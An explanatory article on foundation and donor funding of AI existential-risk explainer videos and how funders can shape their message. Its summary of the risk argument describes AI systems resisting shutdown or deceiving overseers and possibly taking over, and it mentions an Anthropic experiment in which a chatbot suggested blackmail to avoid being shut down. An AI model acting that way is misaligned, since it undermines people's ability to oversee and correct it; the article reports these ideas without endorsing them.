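# Philanthropic funding of AI risk explainer videos, and where education ends and advocacy begins

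## AI risk explainers and the people who pay for them

An AI risk explainer is a video or similar work that explains to non-specialists why advanced artificial intelligence might be dangerous. Some show one presenter talking to a camera. Others are animated films, or documentaries that a hired crew shoots with cinema cameras. Most are free to watch on YouTube, and few earn enough from advertising to cover their costs. Since about 2019, foundations and donor funds concerned about an AI catastrophe have paid for many of them.

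These donors mainly fear existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some of the videos also cover other ways AI could do harm, such as by helping someone design a biological weapon, but the genre's central argument is about AI that people can no longer control.

### The argument in four steps

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at essentially every intellectual task. Progress could speed up near the end, because AI that can do AI research would help to build its own successors.
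2. Its goals may not be ours. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it line by line. They train it, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the system may learn to pursue something other than what they meant to reward. The difference might show only in situations that never came up in training.
3. We may be unable to correct it. A system with almost any goal will get further if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so a capable one would have a reason to resist being switched off or to deceive the people overseeing it. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.
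4. The result could be extinction. A system that outmatches humanity and that nobody can stop might take the resources people need to live, or remove people because they could interfere.

The conclusion needs all four steps. Someone who expects engineers to keep correcting their systems without much trouble can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion. People who accept the argument seldom claim certainty, but they put high odds on such a grave outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Many other experts think the danger is far-fetched.

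### Who makes the videos

Robert Miles appears on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and runs his own channel on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. When the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch asked people to name AI safety YouTubers, essentially everyone named Miles first, and a few said they owed their careers in the field partly to his videos. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch used the average Miles video as the standard for judging everyone else's.

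Rational Animations makes animated essays and stories. Its founder, who publishes as Writer, started it with a girlfriend in February 2021. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) gave its mission as spreading ideas about rationality and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the top priorities, because the future at stake could be very long and hold a great many people. The channel also turned toward AI safety. By April 2025 it had a team of about 40 and 351,000 subscribers, and its description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*, named AI safety as a particular focus.

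Kurzgesagt is a much larger, general science channel that covers AI among many other subjects. It says on its partnership page that it reaches more than 25 million people in nine languages. Outside organizations can become credited sponsors by paying a video's production costs, and past partners include the Red Cross, the European Union, the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long interest in AI risk.

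AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The channel opened in July 2025 with Aric Floyd as presenter, and its first film dramatised *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that includes possible human extinction. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by that December, according to Messinger (2025) in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, and has since passed 10 million. Even so, the makers felt that they had not been stating their main message directly. Messinger and Floyd (2026) explained in *New Video* that they based their third long film on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they wanted to present a whole argument for existential risk at least once. They added that they did not agree with everything in the book.

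Drew Spartz makes Species, a channel with more than 300,000 subscribers. Spartz first covered developments in the AI industry and has lately turned to narrative videos, some of which depict ways superhuman AI could take over the world. Unlike most of the channels Abramovitch examined, Species earns its own money.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, has paid some of the largest sums for AI risk explainers. Records from before that date carry the old name. The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), though for most of its history its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New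 Name*, 2025). It has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, mostly for causes unrelated to AI. Other donors now supply a growing share, with over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes by considering how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little funding it receives, and how much additional funding would help. AI safety has been on the list since 2015. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that the market will spend too little on safety because a company that advances AI is rewarded at once, while the risk is uncertain, distant and falls on others. The same staff arranged production contracts with Kurzgesagt, under which the funder pays for specified videos. The organization, then called Open Philanthropy, described their subject matter as effective altruism and improving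 humanity's long-run future, which is much broader than AI.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale. It pooled gifts from many donors and distributed them as grants, meaning money for a stated purpose with no product owed in return. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund's managers favoured individuals and small projects that large foundations tend to overlook, and Miles was among the people they backed early. In 2026 they announced that the fund would close, with a last round of grants planned for late that year. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers had moved into the field and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The Transformative AI Fund has a new team and covers many of the same areas.

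Manifund is a funding platform that lets chosen individuals, including Abramovitch, decide where some of the money goes. AI safety videos have been among its most popular projects.

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also take public positions on what governments and companies should do about AI. The institute, a nonprofit, pays creators through a programme it launched in 2025. On the programme's page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, it accuses AI companies of racing recklessly towards systems they have no way to control, and invites applications from people who can explain such issues to their own audiences. ControlAI is a campaign group whose *About Us* page lists videos alongside draft bills and efforts to influence policymakers. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may make lobbying its main work. Its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing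 extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that they want an international ban on developing superintelligence and plan to achieve it by informing governments and the public. ControlAI mostly sponsors creators who already have an audience, including SciShow, the science channel of the author and YouTuber Hank Green.

### From elites to the public

For about a decade, donors who feared AI catastrophe tried mostly to persuade influential people, and their early video grants fit that pattern. When the Long-Term Future Fund renewed its support for Miles in 2020, fund manager Oliver Habryka praised him for trying to interest future researchers instead of seeking the largest possible audience, and for keeping the subject out of politics. Habryka saw at least a 5 percent chance that growing the field at that time would be harmful, since newcomers might spread bad ideas and make coordination harder.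 EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) gives his full reasoning.

By the spring of 2026, some people in the same movement were coaching creators known for videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips. The Washington Post described the change that April in an article also available in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Post reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which had helped place people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but the public had hardly noticed. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

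A wider appeal looked promising because AI was improving so fast that warnings about it might sound less like science fiction. Anger at AI companies had also spread across the political spectrum, which gave the movement allies it had never had. Some of the groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, and others thought time to act was running out. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later started the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Post there was now plenty of research for policymakers but too few people who could explain it to everyone else.

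Groups that wanted a mass audience also struggled to build one themselves. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million. Donors therefore began to pay for established creators and to train new ones. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week residence in San Francisco, took 11 creators from more than 150 applicants in early 2026 and required them to devote 60 percent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. Miles, Spartz and the AI in Context team were among the mentors. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by one of the founders, reports that 60 percent of the fellows went on to funding, contracts or partnerships with groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI.

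Philanthropic funding doesn't account for all of the public's interest in AI risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote a post on X accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios put the post at over 110 million views, about ten times as many as the most successful AI in Context film.

### Why it matters who pays

If a foundation paid Kurzgesagt for a film about volcanoes, knowing about the payment would help viewers understand why the film exists, but not much else. Geologists agree on why magma rises, viewers can look up the explanation in any library, and the foundation would have nothing to gain from viewers believing one thing about magma rather than another. If the script contained a mistake, someone would probably point it out in the comments.

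A film about whether AI could kill everyone is harder to check. Informed people disagree, so the writer has to decide whose estimate to quote, how long to spend on objections, and whether to say "will" or "might". Viewers have no agreed answer to check those decisions against, so they have to trust the presenter. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, by Messinger and Floyd, explains that the new channel began with a story because a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would rely more heavily on viewers' trust, which the channel did not yet have.

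Funders usually have an opinion on the point in dispute. Abramovitch's method for comparing channels includes that opinion in the calculation. It multiplies viewing minutes by several scores, one of which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the funder most wants viewers to hear. Donors to any cause probably make a similar judgment informally. With this method, though, a channel can be accurate, popular and cheap and still score badly because of its conclusions.

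The funding is a reason to look closely at the videos, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, because videos with sound arguments also need money. Creators who accept funding don't have to agree with the funders. After making a sponsored SciShow episode with ControlAI, Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, though he took the opposite view seriously.

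Others see something closer to a conspiracy. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, believed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of the technology. Sacks has an interest too, since he has now launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, to campaign on AI. Meta and OpenAI back other super PACs. Moskovitz doesn't fit the charge neatly, because he was also an early investor in Anthropic.

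How much of the charge is justified depends on the facts of each case, including who paid whom, whether the money bought a specified film or kept a channel going, and whether the video presents as settled what experts still dispute. It also depends on whether funders can change what viewers hear without reading a script, when explaining a danger becomes campaigning against it, and how much creators owe their audience in disclosing their funding and including opposing views. The same standards must apply to videos that AI companies pay for.

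## What the grants were and what they were for

One of the earliest grants for AI risk explainers, for less than $40,000, went to Robert Miles in 2019. Most of the documented funding between then and 2026 came from Open Philanthropy. By 2026, donors were also funding more general storytelling. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), for example, is a $250,000 grant to get storytellers covering AI safety in mass media.

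Open Philanthropy usually made grants, but it hired Kurzgesagt under production contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes one of these contracts, and Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's descriptions, covers another in *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio — Video Production* describes a grant to a company that made animated films about effective altruism itself.

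### The halved grant to Rational Animations

Open Philanthropy supported Rational Animations in three rounds. It recommended two grants totaling $285,000 in November 2021 and added $1,000,000 in May 2023. Sources list different amounts for the February 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy put it at €2,740,000 ($2,980,355) over two years and still showed that figure in October 2025. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* gives €1,370,000 ($1,495,355) over the same two years and mentions an update to the amount in January 2025. Neither source explains the difference.

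The new amount is exactly half the old one in euros but slightly more than half in dollars, and the two dollar figures differ by exactly $1,485,000. A conversion at the day's exchange rate rarely produces such a round number, but an estimate often does. Most likely, Open Philanthropy planned two equal payments, converted the first to dollars when it sent the money, estimated the dollar value of the second, and then removed the second about a year later. Even if so, it is unclear who decided to stop and whether money from elsewhere replaced the second payment.

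Other evidence also favours the lower amount. In 2025 Abramovitch added up Open Philanthropy's grants to the channel and got $2.785 million. This is close to the $2,780,355 that the grants come to with the halved figure, and too low for the full one. Rational Animations then told Abramovitch that its grants from all funders totalled $4,395,132. Abramovitch had also found $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. If Open Philanthropy had paid the full €2.74 million, its grants and the FTX money would together exceed the channel's total by about $270,000.

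### The main payments

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund | Robert Miles | September 2020 | $60,000 | "Creating quality videos on AI safety", and media support for AI safety organisations | Grant |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Robert Miles | 2019, 2022, 2023 | $39,000, $82,000, $121,575 | Wording not confirmed | Grants |
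| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | November 2021 | $285,000 | "animation costs for YouTube videos about AI and AI risk", and for some related topics | Two grants |
| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | May 2023 | $1,000,000 | Same wording | Grant |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Rational Animations | February 2024 | €1,370,000 ($1,495,355), earlier €2,740,000 | Same wording | Grant over two years |
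| FTX Future Fund | Rational Animations | 2022 | $400,000, according to Abramovitch | Wording not confirmed | Grant |
| Open Philanthropy | Kurzgesagt | Probably December 2021 | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) | Videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future", and translations | Production contract over two years |
| Open Philanthropy, via Longterm Wiki | Kurzgesagt | March 2022 | About $3 million | Short videos for platforms such as TikTok, some of them on the same topics | Production contract |
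| Open Philanthropy, via Longterm Wiki | Kurzgesagt | May 2023 | About $1.7 million | Video production | Not confirmed |
| Open Philanthropy | Should We Studio | January 2022 | $2,320,000 | Animated videos to "introduce viewers to effective altruism and related concepts" | Grant over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | Should We Studio | 2023 | $245,000 | Almost the same wording | Grant |
| Future of Life Institute | Creators in its Digital Media Accelerator | Since 2025 | Reportedly 30 projects and a planned $100,000 a month | Helping creators "produce content, grow channels, spread the word to new audiences" | Project funding |
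| Future of Life Institute | AI Narrative Project | May 2026 | $250,000 | Engaging "storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media" | Grant |

Two entries need caution. The date of Kurzgesagt's first contract is inferred from the description of the March 2022 contract, which refers to support the previous December. The records of Miles's 2019, 2022 and 2023 grants come from secondary listings, although Oliver Habryka described the 2020 grant as mostly a renewal, which implies an earlier one. With the $60,000 from 2020, these grants total $302,575, which agrees with the roughly $300,000 that Abramovitch found on the Donations List Website, a public database of charitable gifts.

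Counting every grant in the table as funding for AI risk explainers would inflate the total several times over. Rational Animations and Miles, whose main subject is AI risk, received about $3.5 million. Kurzgesagt and Should We Studio received about $9.9 million for films on a much wider range of subjects. Kurzgesagt also planned to spend part of its money on translating videos it had already made, and Open Philanthropy expected only some of the short videos to touch on its topics.

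Should We Studio started with about eight times as much funding as Rational Animations. Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)* lists its 2023 payment as an "exit grant", meaning a final payment to an organisation that a funder has decided to stop supporting. That year, Open Philanthropy gave Rational Animations more than three times what it had given in 2021.

These sums are modest for the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of donors, counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, across 226 awards. The average award was about $1.8 million, more than Rational Animations received in any single round.

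### Videos as community building

The descriptions of Rational Animations' grants list AI first, followed by rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. They do not commit the channel to particular conclusions about these subjects, including how dangerous AI is or what policy should address the danger. The channel used that latitude in the releases that Writer posted between late 2023 and mid-2025, which include films about extreme poverty, deaths from diarrhoea and uploading a human mind to a computer. Others cover technical problems such as goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

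More specifically, Open Philanthropy wanted such videos to help expand the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do enormous harm across the world, such as pandemics and advanced AI. It described the focus area behind the 2023 grant as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", and used the same phrase in 2024. The 2021 money came from a call for applications for outreach projects that would help in "growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks".

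Open Philanthropy later removed the phrase from its page on the 2024 grant and called the focus area "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" instead. Good Ventures kept the older wording. Open Philanthropy seems to have renamed the whole programme, so the new name is little evidence that plans for the videos changed.

The programme's other grants help show its purpose, which was to bring people into the AI safety field and help them once they were there. Alongside Should We Studio's grant for animated videos, Open Philanthropy lists $350,000 for a summer fellowship in which people work with established AI safety researchers, and $6.65 million over two years for events, outreach and other programmes run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

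If someone watches a Rational Animations video, understands the argument, and goes back to a job in accounting, the people who run a science museum would be delighted, but that would be a partial success at best for a programme that exists to build a community. Open Philanthropy attached the label to everything in the programme, though, so it doesn't show how much recruitment mattered in the decision to fund this channel.

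The first grant to Should We Studio had a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy wanted more people "motivated to improve the long-term future" and didn't mention AI. When it described the Kurzgesagt contract, it named topics and translation but didn't mention building a community.

Miles's 2020 grant of $60,000 was for a YouTube channel and for communication and media support to AI safety organisations. Habryka noted that Miles was already helping some of these organisations make videos about their ideas. The full amount therefore can't be counted as the cost of Miles's own videos. The grant was about 15 percent of what EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund paid out in that round, and only two of the other 11 recipients got more, at $75,000 each.

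### Newer programmes pay many creators at once

Since 2025, some of the money has gone to programmes that support groups of creators. The largest with a reported budget is the Future of Life Institute's accelerator. The plan was to spend $100,000 a month, which would come to $1.2 million a year, close to what Rational Animations received in its better-funded years. The institute does not give the budget or the number of projects on the programme's page.

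The 30 projects needn't all be explainers. The Future of Life Institute's examples of what it might support include a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter about research papers, and a short series on AI and jobs from someone who usually covers education. It especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly.

In 2025 Mox, a San Francisco workspace, proposed a paid, full-time, three-month fellowship for 20 AI safety communicators. Fellows would make long videos, podcasts or short clips, depending on what suited them. Mox justified the expense with an estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing.

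The Frame Fellowship was about half that size. Its fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views or more, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. That is an average of roughly 27,000 views each. AI in Context's first film drew more views than all of the fellows' content combined, although one might reasonably expect most of a fellowship's results to come after it ends.

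### What the videos cost

By Abramovitch's account, Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels in the comparison combined. The obvious reason is that animation takes more work, since someone has to draw every second of the video, while a presenter can record an explanation in an afternoon.

AI in Context spent far less on its first film, though the film looked expensive. Floyd told Abramovitch that it cost $50,750 in direct spending and about $75,200 in staff time, or roughly $126,000 in total. The team later put the total nearer $160,000. Both estimates include about $50,000 in direct costs, so they differ almost entirely in how they value some 450 hours of staff work. A second film cost about $174,000, partly because crews and studios are expensive in the San Francisco Bay Area. With the money Rational Animations had received by 2025, AI in Context could have made 25 to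 35 such films.

By September 2025, Spartz had spent about $100,000 on all the videos for his channel, Species, and he valued a year of his own time at another $100,000. Together, these amounts are less than a twentieth of Rational Animations' total.

Unpaid work complicates these comparisons. Abramovitch asked creators what they would have charged for it and counted that as a cost. One maker of short clips objected that the channel was listed at a cost of $24,000 when it had received only $8,000, for four weeks at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that the creator had really worked for about 13 weeks, so the figure should be $26,000. Counting the unpaid weeks helps a donor who wants to know what a video required, but they don't belong in a total of what philanthropists paid.

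There is no usable cost figure for Miles's channel. Miles had not replied when Abramovitch published an estimate of $1 million, which assumes that the channel needed about $100,000 a year for ten years. That rate appears to come from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, so it would be circular to use the estimate to calculate what share of the cost the fund had covered.

Open Philanthropy supplied about 63 percent of Rational Animations' confirmed grants, and the FTX Future Fund about 9 percent, based on the channel's own total. The channel therefore depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, even after the cut to the 2024 grant.

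### Missing money

The other 28 percent, about $1.2 million, doesn't appear in the grants that Abramovitch found. Abramovitch knew some would be missing and added about 10 percent for individuals and smaller grantmakers, for an estimate of roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations supplied a total about a quarter higher. If a researcher looking for the channel's funding could miss that much, ordinary viewers have little chance of working it out.

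Rational Animations may have earned other income. Writer announced in March 2024 that the channel would offer animation and writing services, and in May 2025 the channel released a joint video with ControlAI. Income from such work might not count as a grant.

Contracts are harder to find than grants. When it described its Kurzgesagt deal, Open Philanthropy said it doesn't usually publish pages for contractor agreements, though it sometimes chooses to. The lack of a page is therefore almost no evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't pay for a video. The Kurzgesagt page is itself only a summary, which Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed before publication, and it omits the terms that would show what Open Philanthropy could demand.

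The Long-Term Future Fund published unusually frank accounts of its early grants, but later let recipients opt out of public reports. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced this change in *July 2021* and said that the fund showed every report to the recipient before publishing it. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues later reported that 52 recipients had asked for no public report in a period ending in April 2023. These recipients' grants totaled $1.41 million, about 12 percent of what the fund paid out. Some may have had good reasons for wanting privacy, such as an employer who didn't know they were thinking of leaving. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether any of the 52 made videos.

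More recent years are less well documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the Long-Term Future Fund hasn't posted a payout report in a long time, and its $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out an unknown amount in non-public grants. Manifund, one of the smaller funders, makes all its grants public. It made 234 of them in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's public count, but they totaled only about $6 million.

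Some spending would be hard to spot even with perfect grant records. AI in Context is part of 80,000 Hours, so a donor can support the channel by giving to 80,000 Hours without naming any video. A sponsorship is a commercial deal and may never enter a grants database. When an accelerator or fellowship passes money on to creators, the donor's records may show only the payment to the programme. The published sums are therefore best read as minimums.

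## How a funder can shape a video

A funder can influence a video in five main ways. In order of increasing involvement in the wording, they are choosing whom to fund, letting creators hope for another grant, setting conditions on the subject, reviewing the script, and helping to write it. Editorial control, the power to decide or veto what a video says, is possible only in the last two. But the less direct methods can have a larger total effect on the public. A foundation that picks five creators out of a hundred may change what people hear more than a sponsor who rewrites one script.

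### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can influence what the public hears by choosing whom to fund, without telling anyone what to say. This is called a selection effect. Suppose ten people want to make videos about AI, five of them alarmed and five relaxed, and a foundation pays the alarmed ones. All ten say what they believe, but the public hears much more alarm than before.

The best evidence that a funder shapes videos by choosing whom to fund would be its reasons together with a list of the applicants it rejected, since like-minded grantees might only reflect who applied. Funders rarely publish their rejections, but some have published their reasons. EA Funds published Oliver Habryka's case for giving Robert Miles a Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2020, most of it carried over from an earlier grant. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem, mostly a matter of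 computer science, to viewers who worked in or near that field. He also credited Miles with keeping his explanations simple and accurate, not sorting machine learning researchers into good and bad ones, and asking researchers at places like DeepMind which concepts needed explaining better.

Most of these are qualities anyone would want in a teacher, but one includes a position. Habryka wrote that AI safety is "not primarily a moral or political position", and many people would disagree. Someone who thinks the main danger is a handful of companies racing each other would call the problem political. Habryka didn't ask Miles to leave that view out, and didn't need to, because Miles already described the subject as technical. The grant paid for more videos that described it that way.

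The same document counts against the idea that donors simply pay for alarm. Habryka saw at least a 5 percent chance that growing the field would do harm, but he went ahead, partly because he trusted Miles to notice if outreach was backfiring and to act accordingly. A funder who has found someone with such judgment has little reason to supervise the scripts. Careful selection can therefore replace much of a funder's editorial control, and it leaves far less evidence.

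### The hope of another grant

Habryka considered the 2020 payment mostly a renewal. Average views on Miles's videos had grown roughly fivefold since the earlier grant, with most videos passing 100,000, and the quality had held up. He also said it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15 percent of the people who discovered AI alignment in the previous year had found it through Miles's channel.

A creator who reads such a report learns what the fund liked. Anyone planning to apply again has a reason to keep doing what the fund liked, and to hesitate before publishing a video called "I was wrong about AI risk". This is true even if the funder never mentions the next grant and doesn't want creators to think about it.

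This route is the hardest to document because the best evidence would be a video that was never made. A creator could admit to dropping an idea with a funder in mind. Without such an admission, an investigator could look for a change of tone as a funding decision approached, or compare creators who rely on one donor with creators who have several. Habryka's reasons show that the fund rewarded work Miles had already done, but give no sign that Miles changed anything to earn the money.

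An investigator looking for donor influence can at least start with the channels that depend most on donors. Rational Animations relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, so it had far more to lose by displeasing a donor than Species, which earns its own money.

### Conditions on the subject

Topic conditions are much easier to check because they are usually in writing. The Frame Fellowship, for example, requires that 60 percent of each fellow's output concern AI's effects on society. Anyone could test whether this rule changed what a fellow covered by comparing the topics of their videos before, during and after the programme.

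The rule governed how often the fellows discussed AI but did not commit them to any conclusion about it. Workplace automation counted toward the quota, as did catastrophe, according to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, so a fellow could meet it without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly covers AI through work and jobs.

The people the fellows met may have influenced them more. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and the people introducing them to it were worried about extinction. At the closing event in Berkeley, Spartz described a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video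 reached 10 million views. The fellows weren't required to follow his example, but a newcomer who learns a subject from people with a shared outlook will probably pick up some of their emphasis. The investigator would miss this by only counting topics, and would have to compare the fellows' conclusions too.

The quota ended after eight weeks. Any fellow who then sought money from an AI safety group no longer had to meet a written condition, but faced the looser pressure of hoping for a grant.

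### Reviewing the script

Script review is often meant only to catch mistakes. To show that it changed the message, one needs successive drafts or an account by someone who saw them. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that advised YouTubers without paying them, gives such an account in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*. It spent about 20 hours on a video by the French YouTuber Ego, checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles. The video had more than 4 million views in its first few months.

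CeSIA says it "course corrected" Ego's video away from a message so gloomy that viewers might feel paralysed. The change made the video less frightening, even though the adviser is a group that exists because of AI risk. But CeSIA made it because of how the gloomier version might affect viewers, not because that version was false. A physicist checking a film about black holes would seldom ask for a change for that reason.

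The group's other client was IA Mania, a smaller channel whose earlier videos had leaned towards accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster. CeSIA found this collaboration harder but was quite satisfied with the result. It acknowledged that working through creators meant giving up significant control over the final message. It expected about one video in six to fall below its standards, which suggests it had no veto.

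Review becomes editorial control when the reviewer can do something about a creator's refusal to make changes. A creator can ignore an unpaid reviewer's suggestion and lose only some goodwill, but a paying reviewer may be able to withhold the fee or stop publication. Hank Green's SciShow episode with ControlAI was sponsored, and the Post's article leaves open whether ControlAI could ask for changes. Green said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is a reasonable defence of his work as a whole, but a weaker one when someone watches only the sponsored episode.

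### Writing the script together

Viewers can look for co-writing by checking a video's credits and comparing its script with what the funder has published under its own name. Both checks are possible for the video that Rational Animations released with ControlAI in May 2025.

Arthur Frost, one of Rational Animations' writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long case for taking AI extinction risk seriously that Miotti had helped write. ControlAI then gave extensive feedback over several rounds of revision. Near the end, the narrator thanks ControlAI for making the video possible and invites viewers to join its campaign. Rational Animations named both writers but did not say how much ControlAI had paid.

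One organisation therefore supplied money, source material, a co-author and notes on the drafts, but the video doesn't include its whole platform. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI, while the script suggests stopping "or at least" slowing down until people know how to control such systems. Perhaps Rational Animations argued for the softer wording, or perhaps Miotti thought it would persuade more people. When a funder co-writes a script, outsiders can see that it had influence but can't tell which sentences it was responsible for without seeing the drafts.

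### Offers that come with a finished script

Some funders bring their own script instead of collaborating with the creator. On 5 September 2026, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about one such offer. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026; roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?"), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, describes the offer as follows. A lobbying firm that would not name its client offered Hossenfelder a high fee to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity. The script specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look on camera, with little room for changes. Hossenfelder turned the offer down. She added that other people pay for optimism about technology in much the same way, and that most such deals stay hidden.

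This is one person's story, retold in an article whose thesis is that public feeling about AI is manufactured with money. Huxiu names neither the firm nor its client, so no organisation can confirm or deny the offer, and nothing connects it to the foundations that funded Miles or Rational Animations. The story is decent evidence that somebody tried to pay a creator to present a script meant to frighten viewers, but it can't show how often that happens. Still, a firm with a finished script has presumably shown it to more than one creator, and those who said yes have little reason to make a video about the offer.

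The best-documented scripted offers come from opponents of AI regulation. One such group, Build American AI, offered TikTok creators with medium-sized followings $5,000 a video, according to Huxiu, which cites reporting by WIRED. The creators were to tell viewers, from a script, that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race. The group's money came through Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said it had no organisational relationship with the super PAC and had given it no corporate money.

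The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards exerting more control over the videos it funds. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for tighter AI regulation with an initial budget of up to $8 million. The public relations firm People First recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans, whatever the size of their following, to appear in the campaign's videos. Participants write to a common framework, revise, publish, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. In the institute's accelerator, by contrast, creators bring their own projects. Knowing that the institute paid for a video is therefore not enough to tell how much control it had.

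### Grants, contracts and sponsorships compared

The legal form of a payment gives some idea of which routes are open to the funder.

| Form | What the money buys | The funder's usual leverage | Example | What would reveal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work towards a stated purpose, with no product owed | Choice of recipient, and the next grant | Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Miles | Reasons for the grant, and who was rejected |
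| Production contract | Specified videos or services | Choice of topics, and approval of the work if the contract provides for it | Open Philanthropy and Kurzgesagt | The approval clause |
| Sponsorship | A particular video, or a message inside it | Choice of message, and the fee | ControlAI and SciShow | The brief, and who signed off the script |

The type of funding is only a rough guide to how much influence a funder has. A channel that depends on one foundation's grants may feel more pressure than a science channel that sells sponsorship of one episode in a hundred, even if the grant has fewer formal conditions. A sponsor can supply only a 30-second message or determine every line of the video. The Rational Animations video with ControlAI is closest to a sponsorship, although ControlAI received a writing credit, which sponsors normally don't.

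### What happened to newsrooms

Nobody has studied these five routes systematically in AI risk videos. Foundations have paid for journalism for much longer, and researchers have asked the people involved what the money changed.

*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, draws on 74 interviews with journalists at nonprofit outlets covering international news and with the foundations that supported them. The foundations generally did not try to dictate content, but the journalism still changed. Reporters produced longer pieces on subjects outside the day's news agenda, concentrated in a few areas that foundations cared about, and they took on non-editorial work, such as demonstrating their impact.

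Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson reached a less reassuring conclusion the same year in *The New Advertisers*, based on interviews about foundation funding at US nonprofit newsrooms. Some foundations gave explicit instructions about how to use their money. Newspapers had traditionally kept advertisers away from editorial decisions, but these newsrooms had no equally firm barrier against foundations.

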